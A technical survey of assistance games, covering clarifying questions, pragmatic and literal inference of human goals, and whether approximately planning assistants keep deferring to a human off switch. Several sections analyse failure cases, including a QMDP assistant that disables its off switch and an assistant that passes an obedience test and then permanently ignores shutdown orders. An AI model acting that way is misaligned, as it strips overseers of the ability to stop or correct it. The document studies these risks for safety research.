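An assistant can also learn to ask questions through training, without working out the value of information by explicit planning, provided that the training rewards what happens after the answer. *AssistanceZero* argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages clarifying questions because it aims for highly rated single replies. Optimizing one reply at a time is the greedy method. In the drinks game, a rater who scores each reply separately gives a guess 0 on average and a question −0.2, but a rater who scores the whole conversation gives the question 0.8.

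If a coding assistant can only complete the user's text, no planning method can make it ask a question, because asking isn't one of its available actions. *AssistanceZero* gives the example of the original GitHub Copilot, which couldn't ask for clarification when a task was ambiguous.

An early alternative, *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), trains two agents together, one that knows the task and one that has to learn it from their interaction. The motivation is that a reward signal carries little information and a full demonstration takes a lot of effort, whereas people communicate throughout a task and respond to what the learner does. This training doesn't need a special bonus for questions, because a learner that finds out the task sooner gets more reward later.

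More recent conversational systems follow the same principle, with a language model in place of the human. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn to ask better questions this way, although the model they trained still usually picked the wrong product. PPO's failure in Minecraft shows that optimising the right total reward isn't enough.

Designers can also reward the assistant directly for reducing its uncertainty, but the assistant that learned to ask a simulated user vague questions was rewarded this way. The drinks game shows why such a bonus is hard to set. Suppose the assistant uses QMDP and receives an extra λ for each bit of uncertainty it removes. When the two drinks are equally likely, a question removes one bit, so any λ above 0.15 makes the assistant ask.

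Now suppose tea already has probability 0.95. Serving tea is worth 0.9 and asking is really worth 0.8, so the assistant should serve tea. A question would remove about 0.29 bits. If λ is below about 0.52, the assistant waits, because waiting still scores 0.95. If λ is higher, it asks, so no value of λ makes it serve the tea. Rewarding the whole conversation avoids this problem, because the assistant is then rewarded for a question only by what the answer is worth. But it learns that value from the simulated user's answers, and a real person may answer less clearly or not at all.

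## What is lost when the assistant uses a simpler model of the human?

An assistant that learns by watching has to interpret the human's actions. The most common shortcut is to assume that she acts as if she were alone. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods make this assumption, and the search in the piKL models from Minecraft makes a similar one. Researchers call an assistant that interprets her this way literal. A pragmatic assistant instead assumes that she is pedagogic, meaning she chooses her actions partly to teach it.

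When the human teaches the assistant, her actions and its conclusions depend on each other. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) look for a fixed point, where her choices and the assistant's interpretation are consistent with each other. The planner has to find such a point at every step, because the assistant's belief update depends on values the planner is still computing. If the human ignores the assistant, this circular dependence disappears and the game becomes an assistance POMDP.

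In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, a human wants soup, but the assistant starts out believing that she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A human who wanted salad and was trying to teach the assistant would have added spinach, so a pragmatic assistant concludes that she wants soup and helps her finish it. A literal assistant, which uses the simpler model of the human, sees the same actions but fails to work out the recipe.

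### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a human sometimes cannot correct a literal assistant in time, even if she never makes a mistake. In their block-building game, one block already stands on top of another. The human adds a third block, and then the assistant adds the last. The target shape is either wide, with both remaining blocks at the side, or tall, with one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

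Let b be the assistant's probability for the wide shape before the human moves. A human who is working alone and wants the wide shape has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, both moves are equally good, so the literal assistant expects each of them half the time. When it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives a new probability for the wide shape of

b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b).

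This is the inference ceiling. Her only other move, a block on top, rules out the wide shape. Assuming she is more rational can't raise the ceiling, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

With b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.4/1.2, or one third. The assistant then expects to earn 0.67 from putting the last block at the side and 1.33 from putting it on top, so it completes the tall shape. If the human puts her own block on top, the assistant becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and again completes it. A human who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it, whatever she does. The same is true for any b below 1/3, because the ceiling is then below one half, the point at which the assistant would change its move.

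In general, suppose the true goal has k equally good moves, the other goal has m, and all k are also good for the other goal. The ceiling is then mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), so a single action can multiply the odds of the true goal by at most m/k. In the block game, it can double them from 1:4 to 1:2. Two more signals of the same strength would bring the odds to 2:1 in favour of the wide shape, but the human has no more blocks to place.

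### One round of best responses

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is to work through four models in turn, each of which responds to the one before:

1. A literal human acts as if she were alone.
2. A literal assistant interprets her that way. It usually picks the better reply but sometimes makes a mistake.
3. A teaching human picks the action that works best with this literal assistant.
4. A pragmatic assistant interprets her as the teaching human and gives its best reply.

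Only the fourth model acts in the real world. The others are part of its reasoning.

Suppose b is 0.2 and the literal assistant in the second step is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If the human puts her block at the side, this assistant also chooses the side with probability 0.34. If she puts it on top, it wrongly adds another on top with probability 0.12. The teaching human therefore faces these expected rewards:

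| Where she puts her block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who wanted the tall shape had no reason to prefer either move when she was working alone. Now she prefers to put the block on top, because this makes it clear to the assistant which shape she wants and so makes a mistake less likely. A block at the side therefore shows that she wants the wide shape, and a block on top shows that she wants the tall one. The pragmatic assistant interprets her moves this way and gets both shapes right, whatever its prior was.

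A human who wants the tall shape prefers the top only because the imagined literal assistant makes mistakes. If it made none, both moves would be worth 2 to her, and the code would disappear. A perfectly rational human acts on even the smallest preference, but a noisy human does so less reliably. With the values in the table, a block at the side raises the pragmatic assistant's belief in the wide shape to 0.31 if the human's β is 1, to 0.53 if it is 3, and to 0.95 if it is 10. If the imagined assistant has a β of 10 instead of 1, the human's preference for the top shrinks from 0.44 to about 0.0025. She would then need a β of about 1,800 to choose the top a hundred times as often as the side.

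### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable, at a given state and belief, if it meets two conditions when both players are perfectly rational:

- For every goal, the teaching human's best actions are different from her best actions for any other goal.
- Signalling costs nothing. After any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

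They prove that, in such a game, the teaching human and the pragmatic assistant from a single round of best responses form an optimal pair, however long the game lasts. The human's first action identifies the goal with certainty and, by the second condition, loses them nothing. From then on, the two play as a fully informed pair would. No pair can do better than that, so they are optimal.

Like QMDP, the method plans as if all uncertainty will be gone after one step. Here that assumption is true, because the human's signal removes the uncertainty.

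Once the planner knows what a fully informed pair would earn for each goal, the running time is proportional to |Θ| · |A^H| · |A^A|. With 10 goals and 20 actions for each player, that is 4,000 combinations of goal and actions, while the coordinator would have to consider about 200 trillion actions.

The first condition rules out many games, because the human needs at least as many actions as there are goals. The paperclip game fails both conditions, because θ has infinitely many values but the human can make only three mixes, and she sometimes has to give up a little reward to signal. The algorithm can detect that a game isn't action-separable, but then returns no plan. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open what to do when one action is best for several goals.

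The method was tested only in calculations for the two-shape game, with no human participants. The paper also describes the pragmatic assistant as corrigible, meaning that the human can steer the outcome to any goal, whatever the assistant believed beforehand. The game has no off switch, so this result doesn't show that the assistant would let the human stop it.

### How much depends on the human

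Simulated cooking games give an idea of how much a pair can lose when neither player allows for teaching. Fisac and colleagues compared a literal pair with a teaching human and a pragmatic assistant, in a game with four recipes:

| Human's rationality | Literal pair cooks the right meal | Teaching and pragmatic pair cooks the right meal |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
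| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the human makes many mistakes, because her signals are then unreliable. In their cooking game, Malik and colleagues found that the literal solution fails up to half the time, while the optimal pair always succeeds. A literal human who wants soup may start with any ingredient, including the meat or bread that a sandwich also needs. In the optimal pair, she starts with tomatoes, which only the soup needs.

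Both comparisons change the human and the assistant together, so they can't show which of the two is responsible for the loss. Malik and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates them. They trained assistants with four models of the human and paired each assistant with all four kinds of simulated human, in a game with four recipes. The table gives the share of games in which the pair made the right meal:

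| Human's actual behaviour | Assistant expects rational teaching | Assistant expects noisy teaching | Assistant expects a rational literal human | Assistant expects a noisy literal human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Teaching, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

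The human's behaviour affects success far more than the assistant's model of it does. When the human stops teaching, average success falls from over 90% to 70% if she is rational and to 41% if she is noisy. Three of the four assistants do about equally well overall, including one that expects a literal human. The fourth, which expects a noisy literal human, loses about a quarter of the games even when the human teaches.

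The assistant starts this game believing that every recipe is equally likely, which may be why a literal model does so little harm. In the block game, the literal and pragmatic assistants behave identically whenever b is above 1/3. The inference ceiling causes trouble only when the human wants something the assistant thought unlikely.

Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with 12 people, who each cooked with both kinds of assistant. The pragmatic assistant was clearly more successful with five recipes, but there was no difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic assistant. But the experimenters had told them which assistant was a "student" that expected them to teach it, and ten of them had a technical background. The study shows that people can teach an assistant when they know it expects them to, but it didn't measure how often they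 would teach unprompted.

### The risk of expecting to be taught

A designer chooses the assistant's model of the human but not how the human behaves, so the model may be wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to mistake a teaching human for a literal one or a literal human for a teaching one. In their example, a robot watches a person to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teaching human always uses the grass. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that the grass is allowed and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is not teaching, lowers the probability to one third. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is, lowers it to zero. If she wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot has become certain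 on weak evidence.

Milli and Dragan prove that the literal assistant is safer in this respect in every game where the players share a payoff. Write U(human, assistant) for the expected payoff of a pair. Then

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic assistant is the best response to a teaching human. The second holds because a teaching human does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal human does. The third holds because the literal assistant is the best response to a literal human. So a literal assistant paired with a teaching human never does worse than a pragmatic assistant paired with a literal human.

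The block game fits this ranking. With b = 0.2, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal human | Teaching human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic assistant | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic assistant fails with a literal human because it takes every block at the side to mean that she wants the wide shape. She wants the tall shape in four fifths of games, and in half of those she happens to put her block at the side.

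Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on real demonstrations from a 2016 experiment, *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026). Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or worth −2, which gives eight possible reward functions. Half of the participants just did the task. The others knew that another person would watch them and then apply what that person had learned to a different grid. This second group taught by visiting more of the safe colours and by returning to earlier tiles, which they did 1.38 times per round on average, compared with 0.10 times for the first group.

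Milli and Dragan had a literal and a pragmatic program infer the reward function from each demonstration. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic program did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal program did with people who were teaching. But the literal program was at least as accurate as the pragmatic one even when people were teaching, which the theorem doesn't predict. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but in simulations where the human taught as the model assumes, the pragmatic program was clearly better.

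Part of the explanation is that people differ. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pragmatic program's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal program's accuracy hardly changed. The pragmatic program was still more accurate in this simulation, so real people must also depart from the teaching model in other ways.

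A more accurate model of the human did not solve the problem either. A mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted people's actions much better than either model alone, but a program that used the mixture was no better at inferring the reward function. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict actions better and still lead to worse inferences about the goal. In their proof, the less accurate model happens to compensate for a prior that doesn't match how often each goal occurs. A model can also become more accurate without improving inferences about the goal, simply by predicting habits that are the same for every goal, such as how often people pause.

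Human observers did better than the program. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) showed the same demonstrations to new participants and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been teaching. They were 1.14 times as high when observers had been told that the demonstrator was trying to teach, and the study found no sign that telling them this helped only when it was true. The second effect is small, but it suggests that the program's model of teaching is at fault and that allowing for teaching can still be useful.

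In a 2026 reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control over the result. They don't test this with people, but the block game supports the point about control. In that game, she can get either shape with the pragmatic assistant but only the tall one with the literal assistant. The literal assistant in this game can't be taught at all below a prior of 1/3, although Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler assistants might be easier to teach.

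Control helps a human only if she knows how to use it. If she wants the tall shape but puts her block at the side, the pragmatic assistant gives her the wrong shape, while the literal assistant gives her the right one. Neither theorem can establish whether she would learn to put the block on top, because that depends on how people behave.

### What to measure

For the block game, the most useful measurement is q, the share of people wanting the tall shape who put their block on top. If people who want the wide shape always use the side, and the wide shape is right with probability b, the literal assistant succeeds with probability 1 − b when b is below 1/3, and the pragmatic assistant succeeds with probability b + (1 − b)q. At b = 0.2, the pragmatic assistant is better if q is above 0.75. A human who ignores the assistant has a q of 0.5, and one who always teaches has a q of 1.

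If 70% of people always taught and the rest ignored the assistant, q would be 0.85. The pragmatic assistant would then succeed 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the literal one. But at b = 0.05, the literal assistant would do better with the same people, succeeding 95% of the time compared with about 86% for the pragmatic one. The right choice therefore depends on both how people behave and how often they want something unusual.

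Researchers should also measure how often the assistant's prior is wrong. Milli and Dragan's ranking assumes that each assistant gives its best response, which requires a correct prior. Suppose the assistant starts with b = 0.2, but people want the wide shape 40% of the time. The literal assistant then succeeds 60% of the time. The pragmatic one succeeds 70% of the time even with people who never teach, because it relies more on their actions and less on its prior. This is the strongest case for the 2026 reply, since the benefit doesn't depend on people knowing the code.

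A third unknown is how quickly people adapt. The ranking compares fixed human strategies, but someone who gets the wrong shape may behave differently next time. Over ten builds at b = 0.2, a human who starts literal would do better with the pragmatic assistant if she learned the code within the first four builds, whereas learning it wouldn't help her with the literal assistant.

The existing experiments don't provide these numbers. The people in the grid experiment thought they were teaching another person, and they may treat a machine differently. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) cites a finding that people read more into an ambiguous message when they thought a person had written it than when they thought ChatGPT had. In the paper's own study, 114 people monitored drones using spoken alerts and understood shortened alerts almost as reliably as full ones, filling in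 the gaps with what they already knew. So people can reason about what a machine means, but this doesn't show that they will change their actions to teach it.

In a better test, people would work repeatedly with both assistants without being told which one expects teaching, and their goals would include some that the assistants consider unlikely. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, show how to estimate from a person's actions whether she is trying to influence an observer's beliefs, so researchers could track how each person's teaching changes between rounds. They should judge the assistants by how often people get what they wanted rather than by how accurately the assistants' models predict actions, which Milli and Dragan's results show can be misleading.

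## Does an approximate assistant still defer to the human?

A pragmatic assistant gives the human more influence over the result, but she can stop an assistant only if it leaves the decision to her. An exact planner defers whenever the value of deferring, Δ, is greater than any loss that deferring causes. An approximate planner may miscalculate Δ, or calculate it correctly from a wrong belief. The damage from these two errors can be very different.

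### How small must the planning error be?

Take the one-shot off-switch game, and suppose that acting is a better guess than switching off. An assistant that always acts without asking then loses exactly Δ compared with the best policy. Its policy is therefore ε-optimal, meaning within ε of the best expected value, for every ε of at least Δ. An assistant that bypasses the human with probability q loses at least qΔ, so all that ε-optimality guarantees is

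q ≤ ε / Δ.

In the example where U is +10 or −10, Δ was 3. A planner within 0.03 of the best value there bypasses the human at most 1% of the time. The guarantee gets much weaker as the assistant becomes more confident. If the average U is positive, Δ equals E[max(−U, 0)], the average loss that her veto prevents. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, write U = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. Averaging −U over the cases where Z is below −μ/σ gives

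Δ = σ φ(μ/σ) − μ Φ(−μ/σ).

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability that U is negative. With a mean of 1, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the action is harmful | Δ | Sampled beliefs needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.083 | 4,800 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 94,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 224 million |

Halving the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 divides Δ by more than 2,000. The density φ(μ/σ) contains the factor exp(−μ²/2σ²), and halving σ multiplies that exponent by four.

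The last column applies the error bound for point-based value iteration. For a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward range of 1, the bound is 400 × ε_B, where ε_B measures how sparsely the beliefs are sampled. The bound has to be smaller than Δ to rule out a policy that never defers. The column gives the number of evenly spaced beliefs needed per world state to meet this condition in a game with only two goals and the same Δ. A game with more goals would need far more beliefs.

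A planner may do much better than its bound, but the usual ways of saving computation don't favour deference. The most successful method that Pineau and colleagues found for choosing beliefs weights the possible error at each new belief by the chance of reaching it. This makes sense for achieving a high average reward, but an off switch matters mostly in situations that the designer expects to be rare.

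Discounting has a similar effect. If a choice about deferring arises with probability p after t steps, bypassing the human there lowers the value of the whole policy by only p γ^t Δ. Suppose the choice has Δ = 3 and arises in one game in 100, after 50 steps. With γ = 0.95, bypassing her every time lowers the value by 0.01 × 0.077 × 3, or about 0.002. A designer who checks only the total reward would have to measure it very precisely to notice the loss.

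### The approximate planners in the off-switch game

The popular shortcuts behave differently here than they did when the assistant had to decide whether to ask about tea or coffee. Suppose again that U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and that deferring takes up a little of the human's time, worth 0.1. The planners score the options as follows:

| Method | Score for acting | Score for deferring | What the assistant does | Expected total |
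|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planning | 4 | 6.9 | Defers | 6.9 |
| QMDP | 4 | 6.9 | Defers | 6.9 |
| Certainty equivalence, using the average U | 4 | 3.9 | Acts | 4 |
| Posterior sampling, if it draws +10 | 10 | 9.9 | Acts | 4 |
| Posterior sampling, if it draws −10 | −10 | −0.1 | Switches itself off | 0 |

Certainty equivalence treats U as known. If U is 4, a rational human will allow the action, so deferring gains nothing and any penalty for deferring makes the assistant act instead. Posterior sampling has the same problem whichever value it draws. It acts 70% of the time, so its average utility is 2.8.

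QMDP gets the right answer even though it assigns no value to information. Deferring is worth 10 if U is +10 and 0 if U is −10, because the human uses her own knowledge to decide. QMDP only has to average these two values, which doesn't require learning anything or planning how to use an answer. An approximation can therefore remove an assistant's reason to gather information without removing its reason to defer.

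In the drinks game, a point-based planner gave a question its full value once its sample included certainty of tea and certainty of coffee, but in the off-switch game, a planner that samples only the two certain beliefs never defers. Acting is best if U is certainly +10, and switching off is best if U is certainly −10, so the planner keeps those two plans and discards deferring. At a belief of 0.7, it therefore acts. To keep deferring as an option, it needs at least one uncertain belief in its sample.

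A one-step greedy assistant defers if the human's decision takes effect within the same step. If the decision takes effect one step later, deferring scores −0.1 and the assistant acts instead.

QMDP becomes dangerous in longer games. Suppose the human errs 5% of the time, deferring carries no penalty, and the assistant can also disable the switch and decide for itself on the next step, with no further observations. Deferring is worth 7 − 0.05 × 10 = 6.5. Disabling the switch is worth only 4, because the assistant must then act on its current belief, so an exact planner defers. But QMDP assumes that U will be known after the current step, so it values disabling the switch at 7. The assistant therefore disables the switch and then has to act on the same belief as before.

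The objection about fully updated deference concerned an assistant with another source of information, but a QMDP assistant can have a reason to disable its off switch even without one. Searching one step further would correct the mistake in this example, although a planner that can also wait may need to search much deeper.

### When the belief loses the true goal

So far the assistant's belief has been correct. Many planners, including the standard version of the tree search POMCP, store the belief as a sample of possible goals instead of a full list of probabilities. If the true goal has a probability of 2%, a sample of 100 goals leaves it out 13% of the time.

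A planner that uses few samples can also miss the harmful cases that give it a reason to defer. With the normal belief in the second row of the table, the action is harmful 2.3% of the time. A planner that draws 20 values of U finds no harmful case 63% of the time, and then calculates that deferring has no benefit. With the more confident belief in the third row, even 100 draws contain no harmful case 99.7% of the time.

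The sample can also lose distinct goals over time. After each observation, a typical program redraws its sample, copying goals that fit the evidence and dropping those that don't, and some goals disappear by chance. When a program tracks a moving object, the object's movement creates new possibilities, but θ never changes, so a goal that drops out can't come back.

Suppose U is +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the assistant redraws its 100 samples at random at every step without new evidence. Δ should stay at 5, but the proportions of +10 and −10 samples drift, and after about 140 redraws on average all 100 samples agree. The assistant is then certain of U, calculates that Δ is 0, and is wrong about U half the time. A designer can prevent this by redrawing only when there is new evidence and by putting a few random goals back into the sample. The assistant then stays slightly less certain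 than it should be, so it asks some unnecessary questions.

### When the true goal was never an option

A more careful program can't recover a goal that its designer left out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how such an omission affects obedience, defined as the probability that the assistant follows an order. In the paper's model, the human gives an order at every step and the assistant chooses whether to follow it.

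"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that some disobedience is useful when the human makes mistakes. If she is perfectly rational, the best assistant always obeys. If she isn't, an assistant with a correct model can combine her past orders to work out what she wants, and it serves her better than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

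The simulations use ten possible actions at each step, described by ten randomly drawn features. The parameter θ gives the weight the human puts on each feature. The exact assistant acts on the average θ under its belief. Another assistant, which needs less computation, uses maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the human's past orders most probable and ignores the prior.

The maximum-likelihood assistant, which needs less computation than the exact one, is more obedient at the start. Milli and colleagues prove that it follows the human's first order whenever any assistant acting on an estimate of θ would. A wrong assumption about how often she makes mistakes also doesn't change its choices, because the error multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The same wrong assumption can change the exact assistant's choices, because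 the assumed error rate determines how far her orders can outweigh its prior.

In the off-switch game, acting on a single estimate removed the reason to defer. This result is consistent with that, because here the human has already given her order and the assistant gave up nothing to get it. An assistant that relies on a single estimate sees no reason to ask for her decision, but gives it a lot of weight if she volunteers it.

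If the assistant's model of the human's preferences is missing features, the assistant obeys less than it should and may do worse than if it had always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features make it more obedient, but it still does better than it would by always obeying. For example, suppose the assistant knows about only one feature, such as speed. Whatever weight it puts on speed, the best action is always the fastest or the slowest. If the human orders a different action because it is quieter, no weight on speed explains her choice, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards a more complex model.

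They also propose a test for whether the assistant lacks some features. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If it would often have refused, it probably lacks some features, so it keeps obeying permanently. In simulations with missing features, an assistant using the test did better than the plain maximum-likelihood assistant, and the test did no harm when the features were complete.

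Even in this design, the test can fail to detect a missing feature. An assistant that has nine of the ten features and chooses among ten random actions can almost always find weights that make any given action the best. It therefore passes the test and starts to disobey.

Carey describes a worse case, in which the assistant's model confuses a good action with a bad one and the assistant always carries out the bad one. The human orders the good action throughout the trial period. The assistant predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and then does the wrong thing at every step. If the good action is shutting down, the assistant permanently ignores shutdown orders while its record of predicting her orders looks perfect. Carey adds that the theorems about obedience don't cover such cases, because they assume the assistant has the correct belief about θ.

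Tests on a robot arm showed similar limits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes an assistant that estimates how well its hypotheses explain a person's input, and learns less from input that none of them explains well. In experiments with the arm and a user study, this estimate helped the assistant recognise when it couldn't explain what people did. But when an incomplete set of hypotheses still explains the input fairly well, the assistant mistakes the remaining mismatch for slight noise. It also can't tell whether it lacks the right goal or has the wrong model of the person.

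An assistant can protect its belief by learning less from a correction, but if it then continues with its original plan, the person has lost control. Under the obedience test, the assistant responds to the same signal by following the person's orders. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac expect an assistant that sees inexplicable actions to stop acting. Stopping is also safer than continuing, as long as it does no harm.

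### Does a small Δ mean a small loss?

A natural reply is that the assistant neglects deference only when deferring hardly matters. If Δ is 0.000002, an assistant that never defers loses 0.000002 on average, and the human would probably prefer not to be asked.

The reply is right if the belief is calibrated, meaning that U really does have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25 across all the occasions when the assistant believes it does. If the standard deviation is actually 1, failing to defer loses 0.083 on average, about 47,000 times the loss the assistant calculates. If, in addition, the true mean is −1, the average loss is 1.083.

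Approximation tends to make this worse because many of its errors lead to overconfidence. Sampling possible goals drops unlikely ones, and features missing from the assistant's model make the human's informative choices look like mistakes. When the assistant chooses among noisy estimates, it also tends to pick actions it overestimates. If ten actions are all worth 0 and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 1.54 on average.

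With Carey's sign error, the assistant prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so it calculates a Δ of 0, even though ignoring the human can lead to a loss of 50. Better planning would not help, because the assistant is already choosing the best action according to its belief.

Calibration therefore matters more than avoiding small planning errors. An assistant with a sound belief and a mediocre planner loses a little value when it fails to defer. But if its belief is unsound, it can lose any amount of value even with a perfect planner, and it cannot detect the loss from its own estimate.

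Designers could compensate by making the assistant more uncertain than the evidence suggests, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that usefulness falls more sharply when the assistant has more actions to choose from. In a complex task, an assistant made uncertain enough to ensure that it defers may be unable to work out which action to propose.

### Making deference worth more than the task

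Some designers give the assistant a reason to defer that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Elliott Thornley proposes an assistant with incomplete preferences that is neutral between longer and shorter periods of operation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that such an assistant would need no uncertainty about the objective.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes rewarding deference directly and ranking it above the task. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five terms. From highest weight to lowest, they reward it for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the other four terms can make up for failing to wait.

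For example, suppose the weights are 10 for deference, 7 for access to the switch, 5 for truthfulness, 3 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for the task, and the task reward lies between −1 and 1. The assistant scores +1 on deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off, so waiting gains 2 × 10 = 20. Waiting never harms access to the switch, and it can lose at most 2 × 5 = 10 on truthfulness, 3 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, a total of 15. Waiting therefore scores higher by at least 20 − 15 = 5, whatever the assistant believes about U.

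Nayebi proves that an optimal assistant in the one-shot game then always waits, and that the result survives some error. If its policy is within ε_plan of the best, and its learned reward is never wrong by more than ε_reward, the probability that it acts or switches off without approval is at most

(ε_plan + 4 ε_reward) / margin.

This bound has the same form as ε/Δ, but the designer now chooses the denominator. With a planning error of 0.05 and no error in the reward, the assistant bypasses the human at most 1% of the time. An ordinary assistant with the same planning error and a Δ of 0.004 might never defer. The margin for lying is also 5, and the margin for irreversible effects is 1 if each such effect has a penalty of 1. Adding the bounds for all three kinds of failure shows that the assistant fails at most 7% of the time.

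The weights also magnify errors in what the assistant has learned. If each of the five terms is off by up to 0.01, the weighted error can reach 0.26. Even with perfect planning, the bound for bypassing the human then rises to about 21%, and the bound for any failure exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Larger weights don't solve this because they increase the error along with the margin. The term for waiting is the easiest to get right because it depends only on the assistant's own action, and a designer could program it directly. Truthfulness and irreversible effects are much harder to specify.

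The theorem also requires the reward error to be small in every possible history. Nayebi's abstract describes the error as mean-squared, which is a much weaker condition because it is an average. A learned reward can be accurate on average but still badly wrong in the rare situations where someone needs to stop the assistant. A sign error like Carey's would violate the theorem's condition if it affected the term for waiting.

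The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. The assistant might bypass the human now to gain more reward later, so each margin has to exceed the largest possible change in all later rewards. Nayebi notes that increasing the top weight achieves this only if the discount factor γ is below 1/2, and suggests limiting the size of rewards otherwise. Such a limit can help only if it shrinks later rewards more than it shrinks the margins. The weights can be chosen to meet the condition for all three margins only if γ is below 1/11, which means that a reward one step away counts for less than 1/11 as much as an immediate one.

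Even then, the bound grows with each round, because discounting gives later failures less weight. For five rounds with γ = 0.09, the bound multiplies the error by almost 17,000 before dividing by what remains of the margins. Nayebi also gives a condition under which the human benefits overall from a game of several rounds. The assistant must earn the maximum task reward in every safe situation, and its planning and reward errors must then be zero.

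The drawback of this design is that the assistant asks about everything. With the most confident belief in the earlier table, the human would veto about one action in 31,600. If each question takes 0.01 of her time, the loss from asking is over 5,000 times the benefit. She may also stop reading the questions. Nayebi gives an example in which the assistant meets every requirement of the design but the human approves whatever it proposes, and the expected result is −2. The human can be sure of benefiting only if she refuses whenever refusal is better given what she knows.

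The assistant also waits for approval from people who shouldn't be deciding, such as a toddler riding in a self-driving car. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that always deferred would lose value unless it could tell the human what it had seen. Nayebi's design allows it to do so, since the assistant may choose the truthful message that is most useful for the task.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use people's limited capacity for oversight. The assistant in its model doesn't have to infer the human's reward, so the paper addresses a different part of the problem.

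### Asking only when it is worth asking

Cautious planning ranks policies by their worst-case result instead of their average result. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that collects models of the world, starting with the most likely, until they cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best. Instead of acting, it may let a mentor choose for it. To decide, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its belief, and defers if the mentor's result under those models would beat the agent's own worst-case result by more than a random amount.

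They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that the agent can be made very unlikely to cause any event of a given kind that has never happened before, even if the designer didn't think to rule it out. These proofs assume that the true model is among those the agent considers. The agent's calculation is intractable in general, so a practical version would itself be an approximation.

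In the off-switch game, pessimism alone doesn't produce deference. Suppose U is −10 with probability 0.3, and the agent plans for the worst case among possibilities that cover 95% of its belief. It must then allow for −10, so acting has a worst case of −10, while switching off and deferring both have a worst case of 0. If deferring reduces the payoff even slightly, the agent switches itself off and gives up the 7 it could have earned by asking. The agent therefore needs the separate rule for calling the mentor.

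If U is −10 with probability 0.03, the +10 case alone covers more than 95% of the probability, so the planner ignores the bad case and acts. Increasing the coverage would include the bad case but also make the agent refuse more good actions. Cohen and Hutter cite an experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Another option is to use past cases to set a threshold for asking. Suppose the assistant estimates the chance of harm before each action, and its designer has a record of 99 actions that turned out to be harmful. The designer sets the threshold at the fifth lowest estimate in that record, and the assistant asks whenever an estimate is at or above the threshold. If the next harmful action is of the same kind as the earlier ones, its estimate is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The assistant takes that action without asking only if its estimate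 is among the five lowest, so the chance of this is at most 5%.

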